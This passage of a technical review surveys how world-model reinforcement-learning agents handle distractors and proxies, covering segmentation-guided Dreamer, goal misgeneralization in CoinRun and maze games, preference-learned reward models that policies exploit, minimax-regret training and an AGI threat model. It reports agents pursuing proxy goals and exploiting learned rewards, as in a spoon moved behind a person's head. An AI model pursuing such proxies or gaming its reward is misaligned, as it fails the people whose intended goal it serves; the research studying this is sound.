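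DreamerV3 failed on all six control tasks when driving videos played in the background. Segmentation Dreamer, using segmentation masks from the simulator, did about as well on most of these tasks as DreamerV3 did with clean images.

Segmentation Dreamer's clearest advantage came when rewards were sparse. In one version of Cartpole Swingup, the agent earns reward only while the pole is upright. Every reward is zero until it first gets the pole up, so a method that finds relevant features through reward can't distinguish the pole from the video. Segmentation Dreamer with one labelled image averaged 521 over four runs. Task-informed abstractions, RePo, DreamerPro and TD-MPC2, a world-model agent without an image decoder, all failed to learn the task.

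Kim and colleagues also trained agents to steer a small wheeled robot along a lane. The simulator varied the background videos, lane colours, lighting, camera and physics, and only the lane was marked as relevant. After 200,000 steps, they tested the agents on a real track with no further training.

| Agent | Average return on the real track |
|---|---|
| DreamerV3, trained in a digital replica of the track | −172 |
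| DreamerV3, trained with random variation | −120 |
| Larger DreamerV3, trained with random variation | 4 |
| Segmentation Dreamer, drawing the lane in colour | 106 |
| Segmentation Dreamer, drawing only the layout of the lane | 116 |

The networks were tiny, with a memory of 32 numbers (64 in the larger version), so the background had an unusually large effect on their capacity. The larger DreamerV3 learned to drive well in simulation when the team trained it for longer. The marks mainly let a small model learn quickly despite distractors. The simulator drew the backgrounds at random, so they couldn't serve as a proxy for good driving.

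*Segment to Focus* (2026) applies a similar restriction to latent action models, which infer a code for the action between two video frames. With the usual reconstruction loss, the model reproduced the background video and camera shake in detail, so its action codes had to carry that information. With the loss limited to the marked agent, the model reconstructed the agent sharply and everything else as a blurry texture.

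### Naming the relevant object

Masks have to mark the relevant pixels in every training image. A short description is more flexible because it can pick out a different object when the task changes. In *World Models with Configurable Perception*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained an encoder that takes an image and a phrase such as "red ball".

They built their test scenes from recordings of three tasks, in which a ball moves between two rooms, a pusher moves a T-shaped block, and a robot arm moves a cube. Each recording has nine versions, with zero to eight moving decoys. The decoys are recoloured copies of the ball, the block or the whole arm-and-cube scene, and they move as the originals did in other recordings. The actions, the goal and the target's path are identical in all nine versions, so a drop in performance can't come from a harder control problem. (The cube scenes are a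 partial exception, since they appear as tiles in a grid and each tile is smaller when there are more of them.)

The encoder trains on pairs of images that show the same scene with and without decoys. Given the image with decoys and the description, it learns to match the features that DINOv2, a pretrained vision model, extracts from the image without decoys. Shen and colleagues then freeze the encoder and train a world model on its output. To act, the agent searches for actions that bring the predicted latent state close to that of a goal image.

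The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded when each world model was trained and tested with the same number of decoys. LeWM learns its own encoder, and DINOv2-WM uses frozen DINOv2 features without a description.

| Task | Decoys | Random actions | LeWM | DINOv2-WM | Encoder with description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 0 | 30 | 100 | 98 | 97 |
| Two rooms | 8 | 30 | 41 | 53 | 94 |
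| T-shaped block | 0 | 4 | 81 | 59 | 49 |
| T-shaped block | 8 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 36 |
| Cube | 0 | 53 | 81 | 81 | 83 |
| Cube | 8 | 53 | 53 | 53 | 68 |

With eight decoys, both comparison models performed close to chance on two of the three tasks. Training with decoys didn't help LeWM much and sometimes hurt it. In the two-room task with eight decoys, it succeeded in 41% of attempts after training with decoys and 50% after training on clean scenes. Nothing in its training identified which of the nine similar moving balls was the target.

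DINOv2-WM has the same dynamics model and planner, but comparing against it doesn't separate the effect of giving the new encoder a description from the effect of training it on millions of examples of scenes with the decoys removed. To isolate the description, Shen and colleagues named the wrong object and kept everything else the same. Average success across the three tasks fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% from random actions. So the description controls what the latent state keeps, and a wrong one leaves out almost everything the agent needs.

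The agent in these tests has no reward head, so the results concern which object the latent state represents and don't show what a learned reward would depend on.

### Excluding a proxy that fits all the data

In the earlier example where the background always matched the robot's posture, the reward can't distinguish an encoder that uses posture from one that uses the background. The effects of the agent's actions can't either, since the background changes whenever the posture does, and neither can a policy that performs equally well with both encoders. A person can distinguish them by marking the robot and leaving out the background, which adds knowledge that isn't in the data.

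How well this excludes a proxy depends on where the mark enters the model. In Segmentation Dreamer, the image loss no longer trains the encoder to record a lamp outside the mask. But the encoder still receives the lamp's pixels, and the reward loss could still train it to record them, especially if the latent state encodes speed poorly. Better reconstruction of the cheetah should make this less likely.

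Blanking the unmarked pixels in the input as well would keep the lamp out completely, so this variant should be the safest against a proxy. But when Kim and colleagues tested it on a benchmark with distractors, its average score was lower on five of six tasks than when the mask applied only to the decoder. On Cheetah Run, it scored 524 compared with 619. When the input is masked, any segmentation error hides part of the robot from the agent.

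Shen and colleagues freeze their encoder before training the world model, so a reward head added later could use only the information the encoder keeps. The encoder still keeps some unwanted information. In a separate test on real video frames with inserted objects, they trained linear classifiers to locate those objects from the encoder's features. Average precision, a measure of detection accuracy between 0 and 1, was 0.37, down from about 0.55 with ordinary features. Neither team tested a feature that predicted reward in training and then stopped predicting it, so the case that marking what matters protects against proxies rests on how the methods work.

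The main drawback is that someone must already know which features matter. Labelling ten images takes little effort, but choosing what to label can go wrong even on a familiar task. Kim and colleagues first marked only the cheetah's body on Cheetah Run, and the agent fell short of DreamerV3 on clean images. When they also marked the ground, which the cheetah pushes against, the agent learned faster and came closer to DreamerV3's performance. They acknowledge that the approach is poorly suited to driving, because nobody can list every possible obstacle in advance.

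A mask also can't remove a proxy that is a property of the marked object itself, because it only selects regions of the image. If a target block is always large and red, marking the block keeps its size and colour, and the reward head can use either. Shen and colleagues' descriptions identify objects by colour, so they have the same limitation whenever colour stops being a reliable label.

Someone who knows only the proxy can cover it up, as Song and colleagues did with the scoreboard in Sonic. This requires less knowledge, but it leaves in place any proxy that nobody has noticed. Blanking pixels also can't remove a habit that needs no visual cue. An agent that learned to run right because the coin was always at the right end of the level could keep running right with that end blanked out.

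## When the wrong feature predicts the reward

Most experiments in which a proxy predicts reward during training use agents without a world model. The best known come from Langosco and colleagues, who trained agents on games where a simple cue predicted the reward perfectly or nearly so, then changed the games so that it no longer did. Related experiments test reward models that learn from people's preferences. This evidence therefore applies to Dreamer only indirectly, but it shows what such failures look like and what prevents them.

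### A coin that is always on the right

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Touching the coin earns 10 points, which is the only reward, and ends the level. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right end. The agents trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard model-free algorithm.

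Langosco and colleagues then put the coin in a random, reachable place. The agents still dodged the enemies, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

An agent that only runs right will still hit some coins by accident, so its score needs a baseline. *CoinRun* (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) trained an agent in the same way and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. The agent got the coin in 59.1% of them, while a script that only moved and jumped to the right got it in 55.5%. With so many levels the gap isn't due to chance, but it could come entirely from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

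In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replicated the result with a different model-free algorithm and a network that had memory. Averaged over ten training runs, the agent scored almost the same whether or not the coin was visible, so it was probably collecting coins by accident.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, agents missed it far less often at test time, and more randomisation helped further. Even 2% was enough, though it gives agents very little incentive to follow the coin. If a policy that ignores the coin misses about 41% of randomly placed coins, as Armstrong and colleagues' agent did, it loses less than 1% of its training reward. Training coins also don't have to appear in every position. In Shah and colleagues' version, agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find coins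 anywhere in the level.

### The actor and the critic learn different proxies

PPO trains a critic alongside the actor, so Langosco and colleagues could check what each had learned. They compared the critic's value estimates on 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher near the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. Maps of which pixels most affected the value highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin.

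The researchers then let the agent pass through the end wall. The critic had learned to value the wall and gave its highest values just to the left of it, where the coin had usually been in training. An actor with the same goal would have stopped there or come back, but the agent went through and kept going right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, because its actor had learned to move right.

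The actor and critic can disagree because PPO uses the critic only during training, to estimate whether actions turned out better than expected. After training, the actor chooses actions by itself. Dreamer's actor is also a separate network that runs without the critic, so the two could disagree there as well. The critic has more influence on the actor in Dreamer, but only in situations that resemble the training data, where the wall and the coin still go together.

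### Corners, keys and a misleading guide

In the first maze experiment, the agent controls a mouse and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which is always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained agents with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, and enlarged the region in steps. Agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large, a less encouraging result than in CoinRun. An agent that goes to the corner first and then looks around will usually find the cheese if the region is small, so small variations in the cheese's position may do little to discourage this strategy.

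The keys-and-chests game displays collected keys in the top right corner of the screen. The agent, which also collects keys it cannot use, occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these pictures instead of opening the last chests. It seems to have been pursuing anything that looked like a key.

Shah and colleagues describe a failure in a setup that was not designed to produce one. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order that changed every episode. Training episodes often included a bot that visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. At test time, the researchers replaced this bot with one that always visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent still followed the bot and did far worse than an agent acting at random, even though its inputs included the penalties it had just received. When the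 researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability failure.

To make this distinction precise, Langosco and colleagues compared two explanations of an agent's path through a grid. Either the agent is heading for some goal square, or it is following a fixed rule that maps what is directly in front of it to a move. The probability of the first explanation was 0.9999 for paths that went efficiently to the goal's old location, and 0.07 for paths that were random until they reached a memorised route. The team scripted these paths instead of taking them from trained agents, and the calculation quickly becomes intractable in larger environments.

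### Colour against shape

In the second maze experiment, agents trained to reach a yellow line that could be anywhere in the maze. In the test, the agent could choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time over 102 trials, excluding cases where the line blocked the way. This looks like a preference for colour over shape.

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) trained more than 1,000 PPO agents and found a more complicated explanation. In the original game, shrinking the image for the agent made the line disappear about half the time, but the gem only about a fifth of the time, so they built a simpler maze in which both objects were always visible.

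They trained 100 agents that differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. Most preferred the yellow gem to a red line, as before. Given a choice between the yellow gem and a green line, many preferred the line but others preferred the gem.

This is probably because a computer stores pure yellow as full red, full green and no blue. An agent can find a yellow line using either the red values or the green values, and both work perfectly in training. Only an agent that uses the green values can easily see a green line. In mazes with a black background, an agent's preference between a green line and a red line accounted for 56% of the variation in its choice between the yellow gem and the red line. The apparent preference for colour over shape was therefore largely an arbitrary choice of colour channel, though something else also played a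 part.

Among 512 agents trained with different seeds to reach a white line, just one both navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. A small study would miss behaviour this rare. World-model papers typically report three to five seeds per setting, which may be enough to show that a background video lowers the average score but is too few to establish which of several equally good proxies a training method tends to produce.

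### Reward models that pass their tests

In preference learning, the environment supplies no reward, so a reward model infers one from comparisons between pairs of trajectories. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) tested what happens when a policy trains on the inferred reward.

The reward model assigns a total reward $r(\tau)$ to each trajectory $\tau$ and predicts that a person will prefer $\tau_B$ to $\tau_A$ with probability

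$$P(\tau_A \prec \tau_B) = \frac{e^{r(\tau_B)}}{e^{r(\tau_A)} + e^{r(\tau_B)}}.$$

Tien and colleagues generated 52,326 comparisons per task from the true reward. Instead of images, they gave the model state features that included everything needed to compute the true reward. They then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, with three seeds each.

| Task | Accuracy on unseen comparisons | Success rate, learned reward | Success rate, true reward |
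|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a person | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned reward scored the bad policies higher than the good ones on all three tasks, so the policies had optimised it successfully and the fault was in the reward. In the feeding task, most training trajectories brought the spoon towards the mouth from the front. The model learned to reward a low signed difference between spoon and mouth instead of a small distance, so moving the spoon behind the person's head earned a higher reward than feeding them.

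High accuracy on unseen comparisons did not reveal the problem because those comparisons came from the same kind of trajectories as the training data. Optimising the policy then took it to states outside that data, where the proxy no longer tracked the intended feature. In the reaching task, an arm that folded up and spun at high speed scored well because the learned reward increased with joint speed.

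Tien and colleagues call features such as joint speed "distractors", but by this report's definitions they are proxies, since they correlated with the preferences. Removing all the features that don't affect the true reward greatly improved the reaching policy, and performance fell almost in proportion to the number of these features that remained. This filtering worked against proxies only because the team already knew which features determined the reward.

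Dreamer's reward head has an advantage over these models because it keeps training on real rewards while the agent explores. If the actor finds a state that the reward head overrates, later rewards from the environment can correct the error. But if the proxy and the intended feature always appear together in the states the agent can reach during training, no reward will contradict the proxy.

### Calm water and familiar places

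In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) built six small grid tasks around proxies. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water to a goal square. The water ripples when the agent moves and settles when it stops. Calm water predicts success in trajectories where the agent goes straight to the goal and stays there, but the agent can also calm the water by standing still anywhere.

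In the other three tasks, the proxy is a position or colour. The goal square is usually in one place, the correct door is usually in the upper wall, or the key the agent must fetch is usually yellow. The proxy holds with 90% probability in training but is unreliable in the test.

As in the previous experiments, a PPO agent trained on a reward model learned from preferences. The team's method, IMPEC, chooses which trajectories a person should compare. Its reward model represents uncertainty about its weights, and IMPEC selects the trajectory whose ranking should reduce that uncertainty most. The person's answers then place the trajectory in a complete ordering from best to worst, which implies how it compares with all the others. Each score below is an average over five seeds, followed by the standard deviation.

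| Task | Proxy | Standard preference learning | IMPEC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | Calm water | 12.9 ± 8.2 | 18.1 ± 2.2 |
| Moving obstacles | Calm water | 7.2 ± 6.6 | 11.8 ± 2.8 |
| Lava | Calm water | 8.7 ± 12.8 | 17.7 ± 2.0 |
| Lava, shifted goal | Position | 3.5 ± 1.3 | 7.2 ± 2.2 |
| Fetch a key | Colour | 10.6 ± 2.9 | 11.5 ± 1.2 |
| Go to a door | Position | 1.6 ± 0.3 | 1.7 ± 0.5 |

The standard method has large standard deviations in the first three tasks because some runs learned the goal and others learned the proxy. Chen and colleagues say the methods differ in how often their runs learn the proxy. IMPEC helped most in the water and shifted-goal tasks, made little difference in the key task, and failed on the door task, as did the other methods. The statistical support is modest, and IMPEC may be sensitive to noise in the preferences, which contained little of it in these experiments.

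Reward models for language models still have similar problems. According to *DynaCF* (2026), they can reward length, particular formatting or confident wording over quality, and training a policy with them can amplify the bias. *The Devil Is in the Details* (2025) found that reward models for questions about images can learn shortcuts from the text alone. These shortcuts work on data like the training data but fail elsewhere.

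### Following the opponent's paddle

In the Atari version of Pong, the computer's paddle tracks the height of the ball almost perfectly. *Better Decisions through the Right Causal World Model* (Dillies, Blüml et al., 2025) describes how both PPO agents and symbolic agents, which receive a list of objects instead of an image, learn to use the opponent's paddle to judge where the ball is. Their performance drops if the opponent is hidden, or if it stops moving while the ball travels towards the player, though neither change would make the game harder for a person.

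In one example, a PPO agent reached the maximum score, and a map of the pixels that influenced its decisions suggested that it understood how to return the ball past the opponent. When the opponent was hidden, the agent moved down and missed the ball.

Unlike the wall in CoinRun, the paddle is a proxy for the ball's position, not for the goal. The agent may still be trying to return the ball but failing because this proxy leads it to look for the ball in the wrong place, which would be a capability failure. In a world-model agent, this kind of error could come from the latent state even if the reward head were correct.

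Dillies and colleagues propose COMET as a remedy, which extracts an explicit causal model of a game. It matches objects on the screen to values in the game emulator's memory and searches for equations that predict how those values change. A language model labels the variables. On Pong and Freeway, COMET found the memory values that correspond to the objects' positions.

In Pong, COMET also learned the kind of shortcut it was meant to prevent. Its model sets the opponent's speed equal to the ball's speed, because that equation is simpler than the true rule and was almost always right in the data, which came from about 8,000 steps of human play. The team suggests changing the ball's speed in memory to see whether the paddle responds as predicted, or using a language model to choose the more plausible rule. They haven't yet built either into COMET or trained an agent on its models. COMET also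 needs access to the game's memory, which an agent that learns from images doesn't have.

### The missing test on world-model agents

No one appears to have published an experiment that trains a Dreamer, MuZero or TD-MPC agent with a cue that predicts reward and then breaks the correlation. The closest result comes from Ma and colleagues' lever task, where weighting the reward loss more heavily corrected DreamerV2's mistake. The training data must therefore already have contained enough information to tell the arm and the lever apart. In CoinRun, no reweighting could separate the coin from the end of the level, because both fit the training rewards equally well.

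Imagined experience wouldn't supply the missing information either, because a Dreamer agent trained on the original CoinRun levels would start its rollouts from levels with the coin at the end and continue them with a model trained on the same levels. The head that predicts whether an episode will continue could learn the same proxy as the reward head, since every successful training episode ends beside the wall.

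*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a learned transition model and a learned reward model. It argues that a more accurate transition model should reduce capability failures, but could make matters worse if the reward model is biased, because the agent would plan more competently towards the wrong goal. In CoinRun, better predictions of the enemies' movements would get more agents safely past the coin and to the wall.

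Methods that remove distractors could therefore help an agent with a proxy pursue the wrong goal, or they could reduce its reliance on the proxy, as in the earlier linear example. No experiment has measured which effect is larger, and this may also depend on how the agent chooses its actions. An agent that plans at each step, like TD-MPC2, uses its learned reward in the new setting, while a Dreamer actor relies on the policy it learned in training.

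### More varied training levels

The filters in the earlier sections select from the information in the training data, and a reward-based filter tends to keep a proxy because it looks relevant. Training on varied levels adds cases in which the proxy and the intended feature disagree, so the agent can learn from the reward which one matters.

The number of exceptions needed to shift weight from the proxy to the intended feature depends on how well the agent perceives the intended feature. In the linear example, suppose the proxy equals the intended feature except in a small share of the data, where the two are unrelated. If the agent encodes the intended feature perfectly, any share above zero moves all the weight to it. If the encoding has a noise variance of 0.1, a share of 2% still leaves a weight of 0.70 on the proxy and 0.28 on the intended feature. At a share of 10%, the proxy's weight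 falls to 0.31 and the intended feature's rises to 0.66. Removing distractors could therefore help indirectly, by improving the encoding so that fewer exceptions are needed.

Sometimes longer training episodes are enough to provide the useful variation. In another of Shah and colleagues' tasks, agents collect apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. Agents that trained on episodes of 25 steps nearly always had monsters around. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after destroying all the monsters. Agents that trained on episodes of 100 steps encountered situations without monsters and behaved correctly.

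It is hard to know which features to vary. Someone who thinks of moving the coin has already identified the proxy, but many features of a training environment stay fixed without anyone noticing.

### Choosing levels by regret

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, look for the useful levels automatically. The regret of a policy $\pi$ on a level $\theta$ is the difference between the best achievable return and the return the policy gets,

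$$G(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V(\pi';\theta)-V(\pi;\theta).$$

Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the policy's regret is highest, and the policy learns to reduce that regret.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99% of levels, and reaching it gives a reward of 1. A policy that always goes to the corner averages about 0.99, which may be close enough to the best score for training to stop there. Its regret is 1 on the remaining levels. An adversary would choose those levels, and the policy would have to learn to look for the cheese.

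The team proved a general version of each half of this argument. Ordinary training can produce a policy that pursues the proxy if the share of levels that separate the proxy from the goal is no larger than the margin by which training falls short of the optimum. Minimax regret training can't produce such a policy if it gets close to its optimum. In their setting the policy sees the whole level, so some policy is optimal on every level and the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on every level, and therefore on any new mix of the same levels.

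Real training only approximates this. The team tested PPO agents on three small grid games, varying the share of levels that separate the proxy from the goal. In the cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests games, agents given ordinary training pursued the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, where the cheese usually sat on a dish, 1% was enough for them to learn the goal. In the cheese-in-the-corner game, agents trained with any of the regret-based methods learned the right goal at 1%, and with some of these methods they did so at lower shares.

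The simplest of these methods keeps a collection of high-regret levels and trains on them repeatedly. A more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random edits to those levels. Given the exact best return for each level, ACCEL learned the right goal in all three games at every share above zero, down to 0.001%. When the share was zero, regret-based training could still succeed if the edits could create levels that separate the proxy from the goal.

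The best possible return on a level is usually unknown, so a practical estimate of regret uses the highest return the agent has had on that level, which can be far too low. In keys and chests, an agent rarely scores well by luck on levels with few chests, so the levels that would have corrected it appeared to have little regret. ACCEL with this estimate did worse than ordinary training.

The proxy need not be known in advance, but the approach requires a correct reward on the unusual levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention world models as a possible source of training levels. That would be risky if the world model also supplied the reward. A reward head that had learned to associate reward with the corner would give full reward for going there, and the adversary would find no regret.

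### Actions that break the correlation

An agent can sometimes produce the distinguishing cases itself. In *Resolving Spurious Correlations in Causal Models of Environments via Interventions*, Volodin, Wichers and Nixon (2020) trained a model to predict how a simple game changes from one step to the next. The player needs food to stay healthy and keys to open chests. In two of their three environments, the player usually picks up a key before reaching the food, so holding a key predicts an increase in health.

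This is a kind of world model, though it is linear and uses hand-designed features instead of images. The team made the food signal noisy, so food sometimes appeared where there was none. The model then relied on food and a key being present together, which was a more reliable predictor in the data than food alone. Collecting more data with the same behaviour didn't help.

Their solution was to reward a PPO agent for finding situations that contradict the model. They tried three versions.

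- **Edge.** If the model links a higher value of one feature to a higher value of another, the agent earns reward for making the first high and the second low.
- **Node.** The agent earns reward for setting one feature to a chosen value while changing as little else as possible.
- **Loss.** The agent earns reward whenever the model predicts badly.

The model then trained on the old and new data together, and the cycle repeated. An agent could break the link by spending its key on a chest before it ate. In these two environments, policies that acted at random or pursued the game's own reward almost never led to the correct model, and the interventions did so more often. In the environment with a fixed map, the loss version worked best, partly because it didn't require guessing which feature to test.

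Filtering features by control doesn't achieve this. The player controls both the key and the food, so a denoised world model would keep both. Telling them apart requires seeing one without the other. The method therefore can't help with a proxy like the cheetah's lamp, which no choice of actions can separate from speed.

### Asking a person which reward is right

If the agent can't find out by acting which feature determines the reward, a person can tell it. Armstrong and colleagues gave their CoinRun agent images without rewards from 50 levels with randomly placed coins. Their algorithm, ACE, compared these with the training data and produced two candidate rewards, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for reaching the coin. A person could then pick the correct reward by looking at one high-scoring image for each. The agent trained on the chosen reward for another 100,000 steps in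 the new levels.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Script that always moves right | 55.5% |
| Standard agent | 59.1% |
| ACE, maximising the average of both candidates | 65.4% |
| ACE, after a person's choice | 71.7% |

The person contributes a single bit of information that the training rewards couldn't provide. In one level, the standard agent kept jumping against the end wall while the ACE agent turned back for the coin, so the improvement doesn't come only from more practice at moving right. The ACE agent still missed more than a quarter of the coins, which could be because the candidate reward was imperfect or the agent had too little training.

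The hard part is finding the candidates, and other researchers can't check how ACE does this because it is proprietary. The agent also already had access to images in which the coin was away from the wall. Without these images, both candidates would give the same scores to everything the person saw.

Shah and colleagues suggest a related approach, in which an agent keeps many models that fit its training data and asks a person whenever the models disagree. The agent would ask too often if it required all the models to agree, and it would miss a proxy that every model had learned. The colour experiments are a reason to take the second problem seriously. When Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested agents from 100 training seeds with a red line and a yellow gem, most of the agents chose the gem.

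## From distractor results to claims about what an agent values

Experiments with distracting backgrounds can seem to support a broader conclusion about what world-model agents want. The argument has four steps.

1. A latent state trained on images holds much that doesn't matter for the task.
2. The reward head and the value head take that latent state as input.
3. Heads trained on such states come to depend on features that don't determine the reward.
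4. World-model agents therefore come to value proxies.

The evidence for the first two steps is good, at least for Dreamer. The other two have much less support.

### Storing a feature without using it

The nearest-neighbour probe showed that DreamerV3 stores a lot of irrelevant detail. The amount depends on how the agent trains, since the background had much less influence on the latent space of VIBES.

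A more serious objection is that the rooms were distractors. The conclusion about proxies requires the latent state to store a feature that tracks reward in training, and a state that mostly encodes scenery may omit that feature. A video that keeps the cheetah's foot out of the latent state could also keep out a small lamp.

Dreamer's heads take the latent state as input by design, but a head can have access to a feature and give it no weight. The trained actor runs without either head, so a mistake in the heads affects behaviour only through what the actor has already learned.

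### Why clutter alone doesn't distort the learned reward

As the earlier linear example showed, training doesn't systematically lead a reward head to use a feature that is unrelated to reward. Most distractor experiments use backgrounds that are unrelated to reward, so an agent's low score doesn't show that it came to value the background.

Chance correlations are an exception, but a small one. Suppose the latent state contains a noisy copy of the intended feature that leaves an average squared error of 0.5, and the head trains on 1,000 independent examples. An irrelevant feature with a variance of 1 then typically gets a weight of about √(0.5/1,000), or 0.02, while the noisy copy gets 0.5. A hundred such features together raise the error on new data by about a tenth. These weights are as likely to be negative as positive, and they shrink as the data grow, so they are unlikely to give the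 agent a stable wrong goal. (A background that stays fixed for a whole episode has a larger effect, because all the steps in that episode count as roughly one example of it.)

In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), the AI safety writer Steven Byrnes gives a more general reason for doubt. He argues that continued learning tends to bring an agent's desires closer to its reward function. If the reward function is correct, more training should weaken the agent's desire for a proxy. But this can happen only if the agent encounters situations in which the proxy and the reward differ.

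### How poor encoding lets a proxy in

The third step can still hold for a proxy, which gains weight in the linear example as the encoding of the intended feature gets noisier. But that example assumed a perfect encoding of the proxy, which is unrealistic if clutter affects the whole image. Let $s$ be the noise variance in the encoding of the intended feature, as before, and let $q$ be the noise variance in the encoding of the proxy. With a correlation of $c$ between the two features, the weights become

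$$w_1=\frac{1+q-c^2}{(1+s)(1+q)-c^2},\qquad w_2=\frac{cs}{(1+s)(1+q)-c^2}.$$

| Noise in intended feature | Noise in proxy | Weight on intended feature | Weight on proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.86 | 0.06 |

These figures are for a correlation of 0.9. When clutter blurs both features equally, the intended feature keeps the larger weight. The proxy gets the larger weight only if the clutter blurs it less.

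Image reconstruction favours large, predictable features, so a sky that brightens as the cheetah speeds up would be a more dangerous distractor than a small lamp. DreamerV2's mistake in the lever task fits this, since the arm presumably takes up more of the image than the lever.

### From a head's inputs to an agent's goal

Even if the reward head depends on a proxy, the agent may not pursue that proxy. A proxy that the agent can't affect, such as a clock in the image, can add the same predicted reward to every action, which leaves the best action unchanged.

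The actor may also have learned something different from the heads, as in CoinRun, where the actor and critic relied on different proxies. Or the agent may use the proxy to work out its situation while still pursuing the intended goal, as the Pong agents did when they used the opponent's paddle to locate the ball.

To show that an agent values a proxy, researchers would have to separate the proxy from reward and find that the agent still acts competently to bring the proxy about.

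### Overestimated rewards without a proxy

A learned reward can also mislead an agent when the images contain no distractor or proxy. Berger and colleagues found that imagined rollouts overestimate rewards. *Biased Dreams* also tests whether the model's uncertainty indicates when a rollout has gone wrong.

The team trained Dreamer agents on four control tasks: Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run. They ran each task with five random seeds for a million environment steps. They tested a latent state with continuous random variables, as in the first Dreamer, and one with 32 discrete variables that each take one of 32 values, as in later versions. The two kinds of latent state behaved similarly.

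Uncertainty was measured with five extra networks trained to predict the next latent state. If their predictions disagree, the model has probably seen too little similar data. In models that predict a robot's joint positions and velocities directly, this disagreement is a useful guide to how much error has built up over a rollout.

The experiment compared familiar and unfamiliar starting states.

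1. For each training run, the team chose the 10 states with the least disagreement and the 10 with the most.
2. From each state, they ran 10 rollouts of 50 steps, which gave 500 rollouts per setting across the five seeds.
3. An extra decoder converted each latent state into the positions of the robot's body parts. Adding it had a negligible effect on the agents' scores.
4. The team ran the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted positions were from the real ones.

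In imagined rollouts, the error grew from both familiar and unfamiliar starting states. Yet disagreement stayed low in rollouts from familiar states, and in those from unfamiliar states it started high and quickly fell to the same low level. When the encoder received real images along the way, predictions from familiar states stayed accurate and those from unfamiliar states improved.

The drift towards familiar parts of latent space, mentioned earlier, probably explains this. To look for this drift, the team projected the latent states from the best run on each task onto two dimensions and plotted their typical direction of movement. On Cheetah Run, a rollout from an unfamiliar state joined the main flow of familiar ones. A model of joint positions and velocities, tested on the similar HalfCheetah task, instead became unstable and remained uncertain.

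The reward comparison covered 5,000 rollouts per setting. The team plots the overestimate step by step and gives no single figure for its size.

The way starting states were selected probably exaggerates the fall in disagreement, because extreme measurements tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. Selection doesn't explain why disagreement stayed low from familiar states while the error grew, so this is the stronger result.

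The rewards may also have been overestimated because the actor, which had trained to maximise predicted reward in the same model, learned to exploit the model's errors. Rollouts with a fixed sequence of actions would help separate this from drift, but the published reward comparison covers only rollouts in which the actor chose the actions. Berger and colleagues also didn't measure whether the overestimates made the policies worse. They suspect that better uncertainty estimates wouldn't be enough to fix the problem and that the latent model itself may have to change.

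All of this can happen even when the reward head uses the right features. The head may correctly give a high reward to a latent state that represents fast running, while the same actions in the simulator have left the cheetah on its back. These rollouts are also a problem for the earlier suggestion that an agent should ask a person for help when its models disagree, because disagreement fell as the predictions got worse.

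A world model can also fail when every part of a situation is familiar. *AnyGoal* (2026) tests predictions for new combinations of states and actions that each appeared in the training data, and these combinations were difficult for a diverse set of models. A model trained on expert behaviour may learn what usually happens next instead of what a particular action causes.

### Values attached to learned concepts

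Byrnes has argued since 2021 that a future brain-like AI might combine a learned world model with a reward function that its programmers write. In people, that reward function corresponds to innate drives, such as the one that makes pain bad. In *My AGI Threat Model* (2021), the AI's value function takes the world model's latent variables as input, much like Dreamer's critic. The reward function may take a different input, such as whether someone is pressing a button. Byrnes concludes that the two functions can't be the same, and that an agent can only value things its world model represents.

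*The technical alignment problem*, a chapter of his series on brain-like AI that he revised in January 2026, gives two reasons why an agent may come to value the wrong thing. First, many value functions fit the same history of rewards but differ in new situations. Second, the learning algorithm can only credit concepts in the world model, and none of those concepts may match the reward. In his example, Tessa punches someone who mistakes her for her identical twin, Jessa, and who then becomes nervous around Jessa.

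If the lamp and speed always go together in Cheetah Run training, the first reason predicts that agents may value either one. The second predicts that agents rely more on the lamp if their latent state represents speed poorly, which is the same mechanism as in the linear example.

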